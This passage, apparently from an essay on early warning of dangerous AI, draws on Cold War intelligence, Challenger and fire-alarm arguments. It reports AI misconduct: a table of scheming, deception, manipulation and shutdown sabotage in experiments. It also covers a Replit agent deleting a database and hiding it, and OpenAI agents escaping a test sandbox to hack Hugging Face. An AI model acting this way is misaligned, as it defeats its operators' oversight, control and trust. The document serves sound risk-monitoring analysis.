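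Sputnik also settled the more important question of whether to believe the Soviet Union's announcement, in August 1957, that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. The CIA had told a congressional subcommittee that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Six weeks after the announcement, anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite overhead, and only a very powerful rocket could have put it there.

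### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Behind this cover, and in separate military laboratories, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they did not understand how large the programme was or how much of it was under civilian control. They learned this mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

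Outsiders could collect little evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a vaccine plant and a weapons plant may look the same from the air. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. Many people in the West also doubted that the Soviet Union would want biological weapons, since the United States had given up its own in 1969 after deciding it did not need them.

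The Soviet biological weapons programme did leave a trace once, in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within months, and in 1980 the US government publicly raised its suspicions. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which can transmit anthrax, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

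The evidence that could settle the cause of the outbreak was in hospital records, graves and families' memories in Sverdlovsk, a city closed to foreigners. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues got there only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and showed in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. This confirmation came fifteen years after the leak, whereas Tracerlab and its partners had confirmed the atomic test within three weeks.

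### What AI would leave behind

Governments recognised these breakthroughs quickly or slowly depending more on the evidence each one released than on the quality of the forecasts. It mattered whether outsiders could collect that evidence without the builder's permission and whether they could easily explain it in another way. The atomic bomb was poorly forecast, but its debris could be collected freely and was hard to explain otherwise, and recognition took three weeks. A satellite broadcasting from orbit also met both conditions. The Sverdlovsk anthrax met neither for as long as the Soviet Union controlled the city.

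An AI model gains a new ability when training changes the numbers stored in a company's computers. Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, this releases no radioactive debris that other governments can detect. The nearest equivalent to Sputnik's launch is the model's release, after which any government can test it, but by then the model may have existed for months.

An AI model used in secret could leave traces, such as a run of break-ins through previously unknown software flaws. These would be harder to interpret than the radioactive debris that revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Only nuclear fission produces that mixture of isotopes, but a skilled team of people can also find software flaws, and investigators have no measurement comparable to a decay rate for distinguishing the team's work from a model's.

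Data centres are visible from outside, but like the Bitterfeld calcium, they show the scale of an effort and not what it has achieved. Later in the Cold War, American intelligence used a similar measure to estimate roughly how much plutonium the Soviet Union had produced. Making plutonium releases the gas krypton-85, so they measured how much of it was in the air.

Before release, AI is closest to the biological weapons case, because the decisive evidence is in test results and logs that the company holds. Unlike Biopreparat, AI companies have reasons to announce their successes, because they want customers and investors. But a government that hears a company describe an unreleased model is in the CIA's position after the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957. It can't confirm or refute the claim unless its own testers have access to the model. They need that access before the company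 makes the claim, just as the planes had to be flying before the debris arrived.

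## How an indicator-and-warning system works

In an indicator-and-warning system, analysts decide in advance which observable events would be more likely if a threat were approaching, and then watch for them. The same idea helped the United States detect the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Scientists had worked out what a test would release, so American planes were flying to look for it and caught debris from the bomb. US intelligence built its indicator-and-warning systems to detect preparations for war, and researchers have since proposed similar ones for AI.

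### Grabo's method

Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, recalls in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that threats such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin led analysts in the late 1940s to start listing what a country might do before going to war. These actions became known as indicators, and an indication is evidence that one of them has happened. After North Korea's invasion of the South surprised Washington in June 1950, the government set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly for 25 years.

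The method has six steps.

1. Imagine the hostile course of action, such as the invasion of a neighbouring country.
2. List what would have to happen first. The invader would probably call up reservists, move units from their home bases to forward positions, stock up on fuel and ammunition, and take over civilian transport.
3. Assign someone to look for each item. Grabo thinks the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if it had fully used the reconnaissance it had available to search for the Japanese fleet.
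4. Record the indications as they arrive. Grabo suggests a single chronology of military events, political events and unexplained oddities, because specialists who each see only their own part may miss the connection.
5. Judge the indications together. The same troop movement means one thing during a territorial dispute and another during a routine exercise.
6. Warn someone who can act. Grabo adds that decision-makers must know they have been warned, and must trust the source enough to do something.

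The best indicators are things that an attacker must do and that countries seldom do for other reasons. A country can hardly invade without moving troops, but it has to take few political steps beforehand. Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union about a week before the Second World War, and almost everyone recognised it as a sign of war. Japan, by contrast, avoided any political move that might have pointed to an attack on Hawaii.

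Grabo wanted some analysts to study only indications. Analysts who write the daily reports have to read everything that comes in, attend meetings and answer their superiors' questions, so they rarely have time to go back to a report from six weeks ago. Yet most crises develop over months or years, and early reports may be needed to understand the latest ones. New indications also often become scarce just before an attack, and someone who follows only the latest news could think the danger has passed.

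But Grabo did not want to leave warning entirely to warning analysts, because an expert on an obscure subject may be the first to notice something abnormal. The analysts need to hear about it. A government that watches AI could divide the work the same way. The people who test each new model would report on it, and someone else would have the time to look for a pattern across a year's results.

### What one indication is worth

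An indication does not prove that an attack is coming. Grabo recommends that analysts judge how much it should change their minds with techniques such as Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Using the theorem forces analysts to weigh each report separately, including the ones they would rather ignore.

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate is how probable the event is before anyone looks at the indicators. The hit rate is how often an indicator fires when the event is coming, and the false-alarm rate is how often it fires when the event is not coming.

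Suppose an indicator is meant to warn of a company training a model that can carry out major cyberattacks on its own. In this invented example, the event's base rate is 5 percent per quarter, and the indicator has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Out of 1,000 quarters, the event is coming in 50, and the indicator fires in 40 of those. It also fires in 95 of the 950 quarters when nothing is coming. Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so one alarm raises the probability of the event from 5 percent to about 30 percent.

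The figure is this low because uneventful quarters are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. Many people would guess a much higher figure because the indicator is right 80 percent of the time when the event is coming.

A second indicator with the same rates, independent of the first, would fire in 32 of the 40 real cases and in 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The probability is now 32 out of 41.5, or about 77 percent. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

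odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Each indication multiplies the odds by 8, giving 8 to 19 after one and 64 to 19 after two.

An indicator's failure to fire is also evidence. If the first indicator does not fire, the probability falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If one indicator fires and the other does not, the probability is only about 9 percent. Analysts who record only the indicators that fire will therefore overestimate the danger, especially when the list is long. With seven independent indicators, each with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, at least one will fire in about half of the quarters when nothing is coming.

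The base rate is the least reliable number for AI, because the event has never happened. An official who starts from 1 percent instead of 5 percent will reach only 7 percent after one indication and 39 percent after two. Two officials can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to worry. If they write down their numbers, they can at least see where they differ. Grabo notes that words like "probable" and "likely" mean quite different things even to colleagues who have discussed the same evidence at length. Some people have tried to define these words numerically, for example by equating "probable" with 60 to 90 percent, but many analysts resisted such precision.

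### Two indications from the same company

The jump from 30 to 77 percent depends on the two indicators being independent. Suppose both are results from one company's tests of its own model. A fault in the testing software could make both results look alarming, or the same employees could have scored both too generously. Whatever caused a false alarm on the first test would then often cause one on the second.

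The table shows how this changes the calculation. The two middle columns give the chance that the second indicator fires, given that the first has fired.

| How the two indicators are related (invented figures) | Second fires if the event is coming | Second fires if it is not | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Some shared causes | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| Mostly the same causes | 90% | 70% | 35% |
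| One result reported twice | 100% | 100% | 30% |

In the third row, the second test adds only about five percentage points. Grabo calls the extreme case "false confirmation", in which information from a single origin arrives through apparently independent sources. In 1973, for example, the Americans repeated Israel's view of Egypt back to the Israelis.

Reassuring results can also share a cause. If a company's methods fail to bring out what a model can do, all its tests may find nothing worrying, and ten such results will be worth little more than one. A government learns more from a second test if different people designed it and ran it on different equipment, because outside testers who use the company's set-up will reproduce its faults.

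### When to act

Whether a government should take a measure depends on what the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent, as well as on the probability of the event.

Let p be the probability that the event is coming, C the cost of a measure, and L the loss that the measure would avoid if the event came. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. One that does not act has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

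act if p > C ÷ L

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. It implies that a government should set a separate threshold for each measure it might take, with lower thresholds for cheaper measures, even when the threat and the evidence are the same.

| Measure (invented figures) | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have government experts examine the model | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | Already, at the 5% base rate |
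| Tighten security at the company | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% | After one indication (30%) |
| Suspend use of the model nationwide | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% | After two independent indications (77%) |

Two indications that share most of their causes would not justify the suspension, because the probability would be only 35 percent. An independent test could therefore be well worth paying for, if there is time to run one.

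Grabo reasons similarly about Pearl Harbor. She thinks even a 10 percent probability of an attack, reported in early December 1941, would probably have led the Navy to disperse its ships. Under the rule, dispersing them would have been right if it cost less than a tenth of the loss it would have prevented.

This rule simplifies most real decisions. The cost of a measure includes its side effects, and Grabo points out that mobilising an army may deter an attack but may also provoke one. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting a month for better evidence may be the better choice if the government can still prevent the harm afterwards, but when the lead time is short, it has to decide on what it knows.

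A government that follows the rule will often respond to false alarms. In the example, a government that tightened security after every indication would do so about once every two years, and 70 percent of the time no such model would be coming. The policy would still save money on average, but after several false alarms people may ignore the next warning.

### Do false alarms reduce response?

Grabo thinks this "cry-wolf" effect is a real hazard. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The Dutch received warnings that were accurate when issued, some from the deputy head of German military intelligence, but each time no attack came. When Germany did attack, on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had put their forces on alert.

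Such cases show that the effect can happen but not how common it is, because historians have little reason to study false alarms that did no harm. Researchers have better data on tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

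Surveys have produced conflicting results on the effect of false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found no such link. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county.

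Simmons and Sutter's evidence has the advantage of being based on deaths rather than on what people tell interviewers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed. On balance, false alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings but do not eliminate it.

Two differences suggest that false alarms have a stronger effect on officials than on householders, though the tornado studies cannot show how much stronger. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while a false alarm about AI could cost an industry billions. A minister is also more likely than a householder to remember who gave the last bad warning. This risk is another reason to make the first response to an indication cheap, like the US Air Force's filter checks in 1949.

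Grabo, like Betts, objects to always reporting the worst case. Analysts can instead report a 10 percent danger as 10 percent, and the cost-loss rule then determines which measures that danger justifies.

### Canaries for transformative AI

Military analysts can base a list of indicators on the many wars they have seen begin, but nobody has seen transformative AI arrive, so a list for AI has to rely on experts' beliefs about how it might happen. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a method for making such a list. It names the indicators after the canaries that miners once took underground, which collapsed before the air became deadly to people.

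Researchers first ask experts which milestones AI would have to pass before some outcome could occur. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make the second possible or easier. The canaries are the milestones that would make several others possible or easier.

Suppose experts think long-term memory would help AI to manage projects, learn a job and carry out research. Long-term memory then has three arrows leading out of it on the map, which makes it a good canary. Speaking in a natural voice would not be a good canary if it led to nothing else on the map, however much news coverage it got. Public attention tends to follow impressive demonstrations, which may be little help in predicting what comes next.

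Cremer and Whittlestone first tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, a term close in meaning to AGI, and later applied it to the harmful effects of language models. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) argues that AI's effects may become too great to govern after the fact, and that early warnings would give the public time to help decide what to do. Grabo, by contrast, wrote mainly for leaders and their intelligence services.

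A canary comes early, so it can provide strategic warning. But early milestones are weak evidence that the outcome is close. Suppose AI must pass a certain milestone to reach the outcome, but has a 50 percent chance of having passed it in a quarter when the outcome is not coming. The hit rate is 100 percent and the false-alarm rate is 50 percent, so learning that AI has passed the milestone raises the estimated probability of the outcome from 5 percent to only about 10 percent.

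A government learns more from such a milestone before AI passes it than after. If the map is right, the outcome cannot arrive yet, and the government can put off expensive measures. But the map may be wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI reaches the outcome by a route the experts did not draw, the probability of the outcome before the milestone is about 1 percent, not zero. That might still be too high to accept if the possible loss is very large.

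Experts who draw a map together may also share the same mistakes. If they do, the milestones they choose as canaries are no more independent than one company's tests. A canary is useful only if people can agree on whether AI has reached it. "Long-term memory" could mean anything from recalling a user's name to learning a profession, so a sceptic can always say that AI has not achieved it. The experts would need to choose a test for each milestone before anyone knows the result.

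### The seven indicators of loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply the military method more literally. Their subject is loss of control, which is narrower than transformative AI. They define it as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators and describe eleven cases in which AI systems have shown this kind of behaviour.

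| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing other goals in secret while appearing to cooperate | In an experiment, Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to preserve its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people | Models learned to target users open to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Systematically causing false beliefs | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots |
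| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or other resources beyond what is allowed | None of the eleven cases |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | An agent trained on a game with coins at the right-hand end ran to that end even when the coin was elsewhere |
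| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe in use | ChatGPT's behaviour changed during 2023 |

The quality of this evidence varies. The drift example comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared versions of OpenAI's models from March and June 2023. Any differences could come from OpenAI's own updates rather than gradual decay in use. Most of the other cases are experiments that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. They show that a model can behave badly, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

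To turn the indicators into a warning, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale from 0 to 5, partly inspired by Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
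| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

One of their own cases is a good test of the scale. In 2025 a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and two such indicators in the same system are a sign of Level 3. With three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, the case meets every condition in the first part of Level 4 except the requirement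 that incidents be widespread.

The description of Level 4 does not make clear whether all these conditions are necessary or one is enough. A cautious official could cite the scale to put the incident at Level 2, and an alarmed one could cite it to justify Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

A more basic difficulty is that, by their account, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use, so their appearance can no longer distinguish a dangerous period from a safe one. An indicator that is always present has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. Under Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds by one, so a base rate of 5 percent stays at 5 percent. Levels 0 and 1 can no longer apply either, because incidents have occurred in real use.

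This also helps to explain why the Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have appeared, yet states that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". These statements can both be true if the indicators are weak evidence. Some of the indicators are broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by AI as goal misgeneralisation, but human programmers also write insecure code, so ordinary bugs will trigger this indicator constantly.

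The remaining differences between levels are how often the behaviour happens, how widely it has spread, how much harm it does and whether people can undo it. The scale refers to all of these but gives no numbers, such as how many incidents, out of how many uses, count as "widespread". Suppose that an AI agent hides a serious mistake once in every million tasks. Ten million tasks a month would produce ten incidents, and a billion would produce a thousand. The level on the scale would probably rise even though the agents had become no more deceptive and people were only using them more. The extra incidents would still do harm, but they would not show that control was weakening.

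Reversibility may be the most useful of the four, because it is closest to what loss of control means. In the Replit case, people found out what had happened and dealt with it. A rise in the share of incidents that operators could not reverse within a day would be much more worrying than a rise in the total number. But this signal could come late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale and may act too quickly for people to contain them.

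They also argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The cost-loss rule supports this for any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avoid. One fairly cheap measure would be to count how many tasks AI agents perform, how many end in an unauthorised action and how long people take to reverse it. Officials could then set warning levels in advance and see whether unauthorised actions were becoming more common, which they could not learn from another example of deception.

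## How anomalies come to look normal

The Institute for Security and Technology says all seven of its indicators of loss of control have already appeared, and no catastrophe has followed. People who see a warning sign repeatedly without harm tend to stop worrying about it. They may be right, because some signs are harmless, or they may have been lucky. NASA engineers were lucky for years with the fault that eventually destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

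### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but engineers had found gas damage on the rings after earlier flights, all of which had returned safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes NASA's decision to keep flying to the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to accept repeated departures from what they expected.

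In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same five steps each time.

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a damaged ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged the possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original requirements. A ring slightly more damaged than the last therefore looked like a small change, and if the shuttle came back, the new level became the standard for the next review. By 1986 NASA was accepting damage it would have rejected in 1977, although it had never made a single decision to do so.

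The engineers ran tests after the first damage and thought they knew what had happened, Vaughan recalls in an interview with Retro Report. Each joint also had a second ring, which held every time. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but had too little data to persuade NASA's managers.

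In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage had not looked alarming. The signals were often mixed, since a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one, suggesting that the latest fix had worked. Some were weak, because the worst damage had happened in such unusual conditions that engineers did not expect a repeat. Eventually the damage became routine, and its regularity seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

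NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it had to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding, and it would not delay flights to investigate an ambiguous problem thoroughly.

Senior reviewers knew about the damage, which nobody had hidden, but they relied on the project's own engineers to analyse it, and the internal safety staff depended on NASA for their budget and authority. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". A government that knows about an AI model's odd behaviour but relies on the developer to explain it is in much the same position as those reviewers.

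Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew in a similar way. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years without disaster. After the Challenger accident, an official commission had called for an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again.

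Vaughan calls the years before each accident an "incubation period". The British sociologist Barry Turner used this term in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) for a period when events that conflict with people's beliefs about danger accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. When nobody has noticed the events, the remedy is to collect and connect reports of them. NASA already had the reports and had accepted the risk, so it needed someone with the power to reopen the decision.

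### What a safe outcome proves

Safe flights are some evidence that a shuttle is safe, but people can easily read too much into them. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Suppose engineers had initially thought the chance of losing a shuttle was either 1 percent or 4 percent per flight, with both equally likely. The chance of 24 safe flights would be about 79 percent (0.99²⁴) at the lower risk and about 38 percent (0.96²⁴) at the higher one. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about 2 to 1, so the engineers should still think there is nearly one chance in three that the risk is 4 percent.

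The damaged rings also support the higher figure, because they show that a part is not working as its designers intended.

Whether a looser standard is justified depends on the reason for it. Engineers can reasonably accept erosion of the O-rings if they know why it happens and can show that it always stops well short of failure. If they accept it mainly because nothing has gone wrong so far, they are normalising it. NASA was normalising the damage, since the commission found that neither the agency nor its contractor understood the cause.

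Frequent false alarms do not have to lead to normalisation. The US Air Force kept checking its filters through 111 false alarms before it detected the Soviet atomic test.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies. In a summary of his argument by the software developer Willison (2025), companies let AI models take consequential actions and over time reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". But models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is trying to mislead them. Rehberger thinks companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. Like the 24 safe flights, the absence of successful attacks is some evidence of security, but it is weak evidence if few capable attackers have tried.

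### Whether AI has a fire alarm

People who are privately worried may also fail to react because they do not want to look foolish. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AGI, argued on these grounds that there is no fire alarm for it, meaning no signal that would let people act on their worry without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky relied on an experiment from Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors told to seem unconcerned did so only 10 percent of the time. Nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups of three real participants, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a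 student alone, all three would have stayed silent only about 2 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees only calm faces.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by letting people leave without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that no AI result short of AGI would have this effect, because people could always argue about what it meant. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence.

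Yudkowsky did not expect experts to provide the alarm either. Prominent researchers said AGI was decades away because they did not know how to build it and found their current work difficult, but both could remain true until shortly before someone succeeded. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later he helped to achieve it. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their confidence about AGI did not come from a worked-out model of progress.

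Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm. Even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in the room while an alarm was ringing.

Grace thinks concern usually grows step by step. In a fire, for example, one person asks about a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, and someone goes to look. Several risks seem to have followed this pattern. A few scientists began to worry about experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them until the end. Small groups were investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences supported their theory in 1976, and national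 bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Grace also cites climate change and Covid, which people took seriously without agreeing on how much caution was right. The bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to a fire alarm, but Japan still had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

These examples are good evidence against the strong claim that people do nothing until an alarm frees them to act, but weaker evidence that concern will build fast enough. Grace chose them because people had been cautious, so they can't show how often people fail to be. The world also had decades to deal with ozone depletion, and it may have much less time for AI. Grace concedes that the usual process does not look "obviously up to the challenge".

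Grace's most practical point is that people build fire alarms, and decide what to do when one rings, long before there is a fire. Planning that early doesn't make anyone look frightened. The triggers for reassessment that Sarma and colleagues want would have the same advantage, because no official would have to be the first to seem alarmed.

### The Turing test and "super intelligence"

In July 2024 the US intelligence community's chief AI officer, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that "we've blown past things like the Turing Test quietly". Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. A machine passes if people exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. The test was the best-known milestone in AI for decades, but officials raised no alarm about machines passing it.

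Much of this calm was justified. Beieler said in the same interview that nobody was close to AGI, and that models good at one kind of task could be poor at another. Imitating a person in conversation needed less general ability than many had assumed, so it made sense to stop using the test as a sign of AGI. But the result was still evidence that AI was advancing quickly. The test had no agreed replacement, and Beieler also said that the intelligence community had no good, consistent way of measuring models across different tasks.

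The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the argument further. Its page *The Lemoine Effect* argues that worrying behaviour first appeared in such small, unimpressive forms that researchers are now "inoculated against concern".

A change of vocabulary could have a similar effect. "Superintelligence" usually means an intellect that surpasses human abilities, which no AI system has yet been shown to do in every area. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, though the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. The existing definition, quoted in *Trump's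 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), includes any machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so a program that suggests films would qualify.

The lawyer Imane Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that if every AI system counts as superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. Under the definition in the government's order, an official who warned that a company had built a superintelligence would be saying only that it had built an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which would then mean banning all AI.

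The practical damage is probably limited. The order does not change statutes, and agencies still use both terms. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to save "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. Other words can also mark a threshold if someone defines them.

The order is also a poor example of officials failing to notice progress, because it states that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term artificial intelligence came into use. On 4 December Trump said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful". The government had recognised that AI was much more capable than people once expected, and it responded in the order by renaming the technology.

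### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Without being told to by anyone, AI agents running on these models got out of the isolated test environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for answers to the test.

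OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together show how OpenAI treated the earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
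| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet connect the break-in with its models |
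| 19–21 July | A new alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests, traced the break-in to its models and announced it |

The observation in May fits Turner's account better than Vaughan's, because it did not reach the people who needed it in July. They treated the outage as a security fault and missed what it implied about the models' behaviour. The decision on 27 June is closer to Challenger, because staff saw a sign of danger, reviewed it and carried on. The repair in July resembles NASA's handling of the putty, since OpenAI fixed the immediate fault and resumed testing without understanding the cause. But two months and a handful of decisions are too little evidence to show that OpenAI had come to regard such behaviour as normal. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", but hindsight also makes signals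 look clearer than they were at the time.

Once the incident was public, few people treated it as normal. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). A writer for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report to a science fiction novel. Hugging Face's chief executive said the incident was "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

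Officials responded too, mainly through existing procedures. Thailand's cyber-security agency issued a bulletin, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026), describing new difficulties in controlling AI. About five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These steps may establish what OpenAI did wrong, but they are less suited to finding out whether other companies' models would do the same. Anthropic and Meta soon said that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests.

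OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and the release of its Astra model, and increased its monitoring of model behaviour. This was a substantial response from the organisation with perhaps the most to lose by admitting the danger, and not what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But it came only after the agents had harmed another company, which had detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might not have heard about the incident.

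### When people revise their views

Some US officials also changed their minds about AI in April 2026, and several forecasters have brought forward their dates for major advances. By October, according to Bello, signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission had backed the Finland-Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would be a fire alarm in Grace's sense, because governments would agree in advance on what should trigger a meeting.

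So normalisation is a risk, but it is not inevitable. It seems most likely when signs are ambiguous, arrive gradually and stay within one organisation, as they did at OpenAI until July. A dramatic public incident is much harder to treat as normal, though repetition could make even dramatic incidents seem routine.

One weakness of threshold-based alarms is that the people responsible for them can move the threshold. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions for a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model already met this wording "under a very literal reading". It said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold.

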